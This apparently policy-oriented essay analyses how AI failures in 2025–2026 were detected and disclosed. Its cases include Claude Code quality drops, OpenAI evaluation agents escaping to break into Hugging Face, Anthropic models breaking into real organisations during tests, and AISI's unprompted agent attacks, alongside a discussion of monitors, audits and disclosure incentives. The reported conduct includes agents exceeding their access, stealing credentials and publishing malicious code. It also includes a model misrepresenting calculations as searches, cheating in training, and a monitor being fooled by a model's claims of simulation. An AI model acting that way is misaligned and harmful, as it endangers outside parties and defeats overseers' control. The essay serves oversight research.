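| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik's explanation was that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning. This was hard to show because Claude Code stopped logging the text of the reasoning during early March. But each block of reasoning still carried a signature, and where the text was available, its length correlated with the signature's at 0.97. Vanik used the signatures to estimate that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February and to 600 after 12 March. The estimated amount of reasoning also varied more with the time of day than before, which Vanik took as a sign that Anthropic was rationing it when its servers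 were busy.

Anthropic accepted that Claude Code had become worse but disputed much of this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company denied that a shortage of computing power led to the change in default reasoning. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, closed Laurenzo's GitHub issue. At least one user took the reply to mean that people had misread the hidden reasoning and the new default. The dates also conflict, because Vanik's figures worsen from mid-February and the earliest change that Anthropic blames came on 4 March.

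The logs have weaknesses too. The percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the good period, compared with about 14,900 from 8 to 23 March. In March Vanik also went from running a few sessions at a time to ten or more across many projects, and requests to the model rose 80-fold. Agents on unfamiliar projects might need more correction even if the model had not changed. Vanik also reports that a filter for catching the agent's excuses was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the earlier zero means little because Vanik seems to have built the filter in response to the excuses.

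The expansion can't explain everything, because files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, when Vanik was still running one to three sessions. The logs are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but much weaker evidence of why. Only Anthropic can see how much reasoning the model did in February.

Cherny next looked at five bad sessions whose identifiers users had sent in. Writing on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, he confirmed from telemetry that all five had used the high reasoning setting, so the new default wasn't to blame. On the turns where the model had made things up, such as a version number, it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and suggested switching it off. Anthropic would have struggled to find those five sessions without the users' reports, and the users could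 not have seen that the reasoning was missing. One user replied that switching the feature off made a huge difference, and another said it didn't help. Anthropic's account of 23 April does not list the feature among the causes.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking abilities left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had already received several warnings.

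In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message exchange or understand its importance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. The staff on call decided the tests could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service. The responders rebuilt it and removed the stolen access, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

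The provider noticed symptoms on three occasions and traced at least two of them to its own agents, but it failed to connect them. The people who had seen the agents in May and the people who cleaned up in July each knew only some of the facts, like the engineers at General Motors who changed the ignition switch and those who investigated the airbags. Having one owner for everything does not guarantee that the relevant facts reach one person.

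Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. It uses language models to sort through its security telemetry, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous agents but says the company did not know which model was behind it.

Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.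 Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and Hugging Face did not argue for removing them. But the episode exposes a weakness in outside detection, because a victim investigating one AI provider's failure may need another provider's tools and may discover during the emergency that it isn't allowed to use them. OpenAI, whose models attacked Hugging Face, has since admitted the company to its programme for vetted defenders. Hugging Face now has better access, but only with OpenAI's permission.

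On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two days later, on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials in its research systems. Nothing yet suggested a link to Hugging Face. While following up the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event. According to the OpenAI technical report, Hugging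 Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team had discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its side. Both statements are fair. OpenAI might well have worked out what happened alone, since it found the stolen credentials without help, but it would have had to determine from its agents' records what the agents had done with the credentials. Hugging Face had a server name that pointed to OpenAI and might have followed it up. Instead, one exchange between the two companies settled the matter in a day.

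### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

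Outsiders mostly failed to notice the incidents in this case. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Nor had Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the machines were connected to the internet, which is the kind of misunderstanding between companies that integration is supposed to prevent. The one partial exception is PyPI, the public registry of Python software. In one incident a model published a malicious package there, and PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real computers had run it. There is no sign, however, that PyPI traced the package to an AI company's test.

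The incidents would also have been hard to find by sampling, because they involved six runs out of 141,006. An outside auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic had every transcript and could search them all in two days.

However, Anthropic had held the earliest of those transcripts for about three months. It acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly would have helped. It went looking only after OpenAI's announcement, which followed Hugging Face's by five days. According to Axios, Meta also reported in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during tests. A provider may have all the evidence and still not know what to search for until somebody else discloses an incident. If Hugging Face had repaired its servers quietly, OpenAI would probably still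 have found its agents' activity on 19 July, but the public and Anthropic might have heard about it much later or not at all.

By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, which was not in the July account. Anthropic's first search may have missed it, or may not have covered the run in which it occurred. The company also judged the models' conduct more harshly than before. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since its instructions had told the models that they had no internet access. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

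### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had its own incident in the same week. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute was running a routine cybersecurity evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, and that agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations.

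Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 "unprompted" actions of this kind by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. AISI knew of no real-world harm. On 23 October it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

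AISI is independent of both providers, but in this test it also operated the agents. Its position was like that of the State Department, which monitored its own mailboxes on someone else's service. The security team noticed data leaving AISI's network, which is evidence that does not depend on what a model writes about its intentions. The disclosure was awkward for AISI because it had chosen the permissive conditions, but it does not sell models, so it had less to lose than a provider would.

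### What the disclosed cases leave out

The outsiders who noticed these failures were users, one victim and a government tester. None was an integrator, a maintenance contractor or a monitoring firm, the detectors that a provider replaces when it takes over the layers around its model. A provider that installs and maintains its own agents will still have users, and serious failures will still have victims, so these cases are only indirect evidence about what vertical integration removes.

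Integration could still reduce what those people can see. Vanik had session logs on a local disk, Hugging Face had telemetry from its own servers, and AISI could watch its own network. With a fully hosted agent, the customer has to export such records in advance or ask the provider for them. The users who complained in August 2025 had only Claude's answers as evidence, and Anthropic took about three weeks to start investigating.

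As with the recalls and the Exchange intrusion, the public record omits failures that a provider caught and fixed quietly, so a tally of published cases probably exaggerates the share that outsiders found. OpenAI's staff made the discoveries of late May, 27 June and 5 July, and told the maker of the affected software about one vulnerability on 6 July. The public learned of these discoveries only after the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, all three might have remained private, and OpenAI would have received no credit for them.

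Some discoveries by outsiders also go unrecorded. A customer may think the answers have become worse, be unable to prove it and cancel the subscription. Or the provider may wrongly attribute a customer's complaint to normal variation.

Reporting laws may not cover failures like these either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's rules might not apply to the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach. In the United States, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of only a few kinds of serious event, and only if they happened outside structured testing. These limits would exclude every incident of summer 2026 described here.

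A fair count would need the provider's list of the incidents its staff had logged. The provider also usually decides what counts as the start of a failure, and a customer may date it several weeks earlier, as in the Claude Code dispute. The table uses the providers' dates for their own products.

| Failure | Began | Who noticed first, and from what | Time until somebody noticed | Who disclosed it |
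|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI's testers had vague doubts before release; users and OpenAI recognised the problem afterwards from conversations and usage | Up to 3 days after release began | OpenAI, by 2 May |
| Anthropic's infrastructure faults | August 2025 | Users, from worse answers | Probably days; Anthropic began investigating about 3 weeks after the first complaints | Anthropic, 9 and 17 September |
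| Claude Code: lower default reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Users, from worse answers | Days | Anthropic announced the change at once and called it a mistake on 23 April |
| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users, from forgetful and repetitive behaviour | Under 15 days | Anthropic, 23 April |
| Claude Code: word limit | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic, from broader evaluations | 4 days | Anthropic, 23 April |
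| OpenAI's agents misusing its internal systems | May 2026 | An OpenAI team, from watching agents | About 2 weeks | OpenAI, August |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, from its security telemetry | Under 5 days; OpenAI made the connection after 9 | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July |
| Claude's three break-ins during tests | April 2026 (earliest) | Anthropic, from test transcripts | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic, 30 July |
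| Unauthorised actions in AISI's test | July 2026 | AISI's security team, from outgoing data | During the evaluation | AISI |

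## What an integrated provider can detect, and what it has reason to disclose

Users and victims noticed several of the AI failures of 2025 and 2026 because something went visibly wrong for them. Other problems look harmless in any one conversation and show up only when someone compares thousands of them. Unlike a shoe shop or its integrator, a provider can compare conversations across all its customers.

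### Patterns across customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the apps as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Outside checks did not stop the apps, which contained a control that switched on only during app store reviews, rather like Volkswagen's emissions software. Some users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot, but the studio's own software kept track of those users.

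Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of copying Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's models, and attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to this campaign. At its peak, the traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 900 exchanges a day, so a single account might have looked like a busy customer's.

A third case involved a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic could see the software as it was being written, even though the group split its work across sessions to hide its purpose. The group returned to Claude within hours of what seems to have been a failed test launch to find out what had gone wrong.

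Anthropic uses software that summarizes large numbers of conversations, and classifiers that check individual requests and answers, to find such patterns. The same methods could presumably reveal a jump in refunds for shoes that never arrived, if someone thought to look for one.

Anthropic is the only source for these cases. It chose them as the most notable it had found, and nobody outside the company can tell how many similar operations it missed. The Yemeni group did a lot of work before Anthropic banned it, and by then it had a simulation toolkit that could run without Claude.

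A provider also sees only what happens on its own service. The dating apps used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. Outsiders therefore still supply leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools.

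These cases show that a provider can see a great deal. They are weaker evidence that it will find and admit its own mistakes, because the wrongdoers were customers or competitors.

### Comparing versions on real work

A provider can also use past conversations to test a model before releasing it. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answers and has the new model answer instead. It then searches the new answers for faults and estimates how common each will be. After the release, it checks these estimates by making the same measurements on real traffic.

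The Decoder reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted the trend in errors 92% of the time. The method also uncovered misbehaviour nobody had been looking for. AlgeriaTech describes a model that did calculations but presented them to users as searches, a behaviour that fit none of OpenAI's existing test categories.

Outsiders can rarely replay logged cases with a new model. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about how leading models behave often depends on data that only their developers have, because users' conversations are private. An integrator could replay the returns of its ten shops, but not those of thousands of shops. Replaying is harder with agents than with chatbots. If the new model sends the warehouse system a query that the old one never sent, the log contains no response, so someone has to invent one.

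A gradual release avoids that difficulty because the agent works with real systems. Suppose a shop pays 100 refunds a week and the update makes one in fifty wrong. The shop has about two bad refunds in the first week, which could easily be chance. A provider that first gives the update to 50 such shops has about 100 bad refunds to examine. It can compare those shops with thousands still on the old version and withdraw the update before most customers receive it. After the trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable. If a fault still gets through, the provider can repair every hosted copy at once, as Tesla did with its driver-assistance software.

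### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

A monitor can read a model's entire transcript and still misjudge it. Anthropic tested its monitors on the transcripts of the three break-ins it had disclosed in July 2026. One monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of the actions of Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious software package. The monitor would probably have missed the attack. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

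However, hiding the reasoning is not a general solution. The monitor flagged the break-in by an unreleased research model, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. Newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so they have not yet been shown to work on a kind of failure that nobody expected.

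Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. No outside auditor could search on that scale without the provider's help. But Anthropic widened the search because its July review had missed a break-in from January. That review had overlooked a whole set of transcripts, and staff noticed the gap only while assembling files for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. Preparing for an outside review had therefore improved Anthropic's own search before METR found anything.

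### A code reviewer with the right files

The best evidence that a provider can sometimes find its own errors without a second party comes from the bug that made Claude Code discard its own reasoning. Anthropic's earlier reviews and tests had missed it. While investigating in April 2026, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer again on the changes that had introduced the bug. With the code repositories needed for complete context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

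The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of past messages, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning. A reviewer who saw the code for only one of these might reasonably have approved it. An outside firm would have had the same difficulty unless Anthropic gave it the other repositories. The newer model caught the bug its predecessor had missed, although models from the same company tend to share mistakes.

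The test involved a single bug, and Anthropic already knew that it existed and which repositories mattered, which a reviewer normally wouldn't know. Anthropic did not report how many attempts the model needed or how many false alarms it raised. It also did not say whether Opus 4.7 would have failed without the extra files, so it is unclear how much of the success came from better information and how much from a better model. Anthropic evidently thinks the information matters, because it is giving the reviewer access to more repositories. It also plans to offer the improved version to customers, who could use it to check their own code.

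Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, six days after Anthropic fixed the bug. In March and April the company still depended on user complaints.

### When each party thinks another is checking

Adding a second party can make detection worse if each relies on the other. Suppose a provider working alone catches 80% of defects. It then hires an outside tester who is just as good, and both become less careful because they know somebody else is checking. Assuming their misses are independent, the pair does better than the lone provider only if each still catches more than about 55%. If both drop to 50%, 25% of defects escape, compared with 20% before.

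Splitting a product between companies can also leave no single company clearly responsible for it. The AI Agent Index argues that this makes agents difficult to evaluate reliably when one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it.

The misunderstanding behind Anthropic's break-ins is an example. Anthropic wrote the models' instructions and Irregular built the test environments. Neither knew that the test machines were online, though either could have found out by trying to open a website from one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's monitoring had neglected evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The company had mostly reviewed only a sample of the evaluation transcripts afterwards.

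Common ownership would have put one company in charge of both the instructions and the network, but not necessarily one person. OpenAI's staff failed to connect three warnings within their own company before its agents broke into Hugging Face. When Anthropic examined its own evaluations, it also found misconfigured test environments, which models had used, though without compromising outside systems.

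Two companies can fix much of the problem by writing down who checks what. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* proposes this, along with a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer. That costs less than a merger and keeps a second company checking for errors. Working with rival companies also helped Irregular see how widespread the issue was. After one customer raised it, Irregular examined its logs and found that the same test scenario had caused trouble for other customers, which Anthropic could not have seen from its own transcripts.

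### The decision to disclose

So far the argument has been about finding faults, but a provider that finds a fault still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose it thinks only about cost. Disclosure costs it *c* in refunds, lost customers and bad publicity. If it stays silent and an outsider finds the fault anyway, it loses *L*, which includes all those costs plus the penalty for concealment. If *q* is the chance that an outsider finds the fault, the provider discloses when

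*c* < *q* × *L*

With a disclosure cost of 10 and a penalty of 40, the provider discloses if *q* is above 25%. When an integrator compares the shoe shop's logs with those of nine other shops, *q* might be 40%. The expected penalty for silence is then 16, so the provider tells its customers. If the provider's own engineers replace the integrator and *q* falls to 10%, the expected penalty is only 4 and the provider says nothing, even though the fault and the cost of disclosing it haven't changed. The penalty would have to exceed 100 for the provider to disclose again.

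For this purpose, an outsider must be able to trace the fault to the provider and prove it. The bookkeeper who finds that shoes are missing poses little threat to the provider if the shop blames the warehouse. A provider also lowers *q* when it quietly repairs a hosted system, because nobody can reproduce the fault afterwards.

The public learns of more faults after integration only if better detection outweighs any fall in the share of faults the provider discloses. Suppose a product has 100 faults whose disclosure costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40, and the penalty is again 40. Before integration, the provider finds 50 faults and discloses the 40% that cost less than 16, or 20 faults. After integration, it finds 90 and discloses the 10% that cost less than 4, or nine faults. If it repairs everything it finds, customers get a much safer product but hear about fewer than half as many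 faults. To disclose 20 faults after integration, the provider would have to find 200, and the product has only 100.

These numbers are invented, and the model describes a company that cares only about cost. Carmakers that recall cars early because they expect the regulator to act seem to reason in a similar way, but real companies also disclose faults they could probably have hidden.

### Disclosures that nobody forced

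Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* contrasts OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which came to light because Hugging Face noticed it, with the break-ins that Anthropic announced a week or so later. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, so the chance of discovery looks low and the model seems to predict silence. But that chance may have been higher than it looks, for two reasons. Irregular knew about the break-ins, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Any of the three AI developers could have exposed the others' problem by disclosing its own.

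Anthropic's post of 31 August is harder to explain with the model, because Anthropic disclosed problems that outsiders had almost no chance of discovering. It had accidentally trained some AI models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because an AI model might learn to hide what it is doing. Some of its reviewers had also dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. In February, it had discarded three days of training after Mythos Preview showed signs of cheating.

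One explanation is that Anthropic has motives other than cost, such as wanting other developers to avoid the same mistakes. Another is that disclosure had become useful to it. By late August, it had to explain the break-ins, and it made these admissions alongside a long account of what it had repaired. It was also calling for the industry to slow down together, and evidence that safety work was struggling to keep pace supported that call. If the benefit of disclosure is large enough, *c* is negative, and the provider discloses even when *q* is zero.

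*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that were producing political posts. One group complained that data centres raise electricity bills. OpenAI linked the other to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no response. Other platforms and governments may well find the details useful, but the report also helps OpenAI answer its critics.

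Voluntary disclosures are therefore weaker evidence of providers' openness than their number suggests. They show that providers sometimes admit faults nobody else was about to catch, but not how often providers stay silent when disclosure would be damaging, because those cases leave no public record.

Anthropic judged the break-ins more harshly in September, which fits the model better. In correcting its July account, it admitted relying too heavily on what the AI models said they believed. By then it had agreed to give METR transcripts and access to employees for at least eight weeks. METR would probably have found the mistake, but Anthropic had also done much more analysis and might have corrected itself anyway.

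### Reputation, law, employees and contracts

Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage disclosure. Customers have more reason to believe a provider's assurances if it has admitted faults before. But a company that announces ten faults can look worse than a competitor that announces none, even if the competitor searched less thoroughly.

Vague disclosure can damage a reputation too. Irregular did not say how many incidents its tests had caused, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Critics could see some of what was missing because Anthropic and Meta had already published their own accounts. If one company had built the models, run the tests and written the only account, critics would have had nothing to compare it with.

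A legal duty to report adds to the penalty for silence, and it can make reporting a routine task instead of a decision for senior managers. But the duty still depends on somebody noticing when a company fails to report, as Honda did for 11 years. The Record reported that, after the break-ins, neither Irregular nor its customers would say publicly whether they had told regulators.

Employees can raise the chance of discovery even when no outside firm sees the logs. If 30 people know about a fault and each independently has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is 26%, just enough to make the provider in the example disclose. Reuters' account of Tesla's suspension failures relied on interviews and internal documents. Integration might help, since the provider's engineers now see what happens inside the shop. In practice, though, employees may not decide independently,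 because one confidentiality agreement or one frightening dismissal could silence all 30. Anthropic's agreement with METR reduces the confidentiality obstacle by allowing staff to share confidential information with the investigators.

Customers can also demand a contract clause that requires the provider to notify them of faults. A bank has the bargaining power to get such a clause, while a shoe shop will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. Business relationships can also delay disclosure. Irregular waited to publish until its customers had made their own statements because it wanted to respect their processes.

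A strict contract does little for a customer who cannot tell when the provider has broken it. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic is the only source for this claim, and it is a competitor with a grievance against Moonshot. Moonshot's customers saw only the answers, so they had little chance of proving a switch. Anthropic could expose it because the requests had passed through its own systems, where Moonshot did not control the records.

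## Audits, reporting duties and data access as replacements

If Anthropic's accusation is true, Moonshot's customers could not have found out whose model was answering them, but an auditor with access to Moonshot's servers could have. Audits are one way to replace the outsiders that integration removes. Governments can also require companies to report incidents, and providers can open their records to customers and scientists or protect researchers who look for flaws. Each measure helps with some steps of the detection chain but does little for the others.

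### What an auditor can check

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside, and some internal documents | Yes |
| 2 | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of test logs, information on past incidents, interviews with staff | Expected by mid-2026 |
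| 3 | Several years | Full access to the models and authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| 4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Not yet |

They recommend level 1 generally for developers of the most capable AI, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Audits at these levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

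A level 2 auditor would also record a statistical signature of the model's behaviour, to confirm that customers get the model the auditor tested. That should expose a secret switch to another company's model. It would also make it harder for a provider to behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company instead of a single model, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Integration makes this part of the auditor's job easier, since one agreement could cover the model, the harness and the monitoring. Under the shoe shop's old arrangement, the auditor would have needed permission from both the provider and the integrator. But a large provider also runs many versions of its systems, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor could correctly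 approve the best-known version and still miss a riskier one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its public August 2026 report on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

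The public wording wasn't false, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that Anthropic was well short of a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered by the report posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

No customer or integrator could have discovered the difference, because only Anthropic and its reviewers had the private version. Audits suit this kind of problem because the auditor can compare what a company knows with what it tells the public. But the correction was slow. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events up to 15 July. METR published its review on 5 November.

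On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

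METR had negotiated the right to say when a redaction mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if the alternative was no report. He also suggested that Congress ask for the full version, which would let somebody outside Anthropic and METR check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

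Anthropic used to have even more control over what METR published. In September, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although Anthropic neither vetoed it nor redacted anything. By November, Anthropic could remove non-public information but could no longer hide the removals.

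### Who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported false results. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relies on other funding and reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Claude therefore presumably helped to analyse the evidence about its own developer, and METR may share some of Claude's blind spots.

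An auditor can be dependent in other ways. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR depends on Anthropic's invitation and lacks those supervisors' legal powers.

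METR's record partly addresses the problem of Gyges. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, even though METR agreed with the conclusion. It also criticised the wording of the August report. A merely loyal evaluator would be unlikely to do either. Still, Anthropic invited both reviews and has said it wants outside scrutiny, so neither review shows what would happen if METR found something that Anthropic badly wanted to hide.

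The complaint about staffing is harder to answer. The November study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can study a few questions well, but they can't replace all the integrators who once looked at customers' logs.

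In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. It is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture helps OpenAI bring its agent platform to large companies, so it makes money when businesses adopt AI. That gives it some reason to avoid alarming them.

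Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have examined. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is a central fund that also assigns the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Anthropic could let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, choose the auditors. The trust can already request an outside review of the risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

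### Licensed verifiers and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would license independent verification organisations to assess whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for the bill, citing the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. They say the public knows about these only because the companies chose to report them. They expect licensing to create a market for verification, which would draw expertise out of the AI companies and give insurers a trusted basis for pricing the risk.

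Their argument fits Anthropic's break-ins better than OpenAI's, which Hugging Face disclosed before OpenAI named its models. But a verifier assessing Anthropic's safety framework might still have missed the break-ins, because the evidence was in six of more than 141,000 transcripts. The verifier would have needed the right to search all the transcripts and a reason to do so.

A more basic objection, raised in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standard claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute, so an AI auditor has to use judgement where a financial auditor can count the money. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish their evidence so that other people can work out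 what the standards should be. The redactions in METR's study, six weeks later, make this harder to do.

If developers may choose among licensed verifiers, a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one, as seems to have happened in Gujarat. A regulator could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but only if it checks their work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for this, modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

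Six companies have promised to hire auditors without waiting for a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

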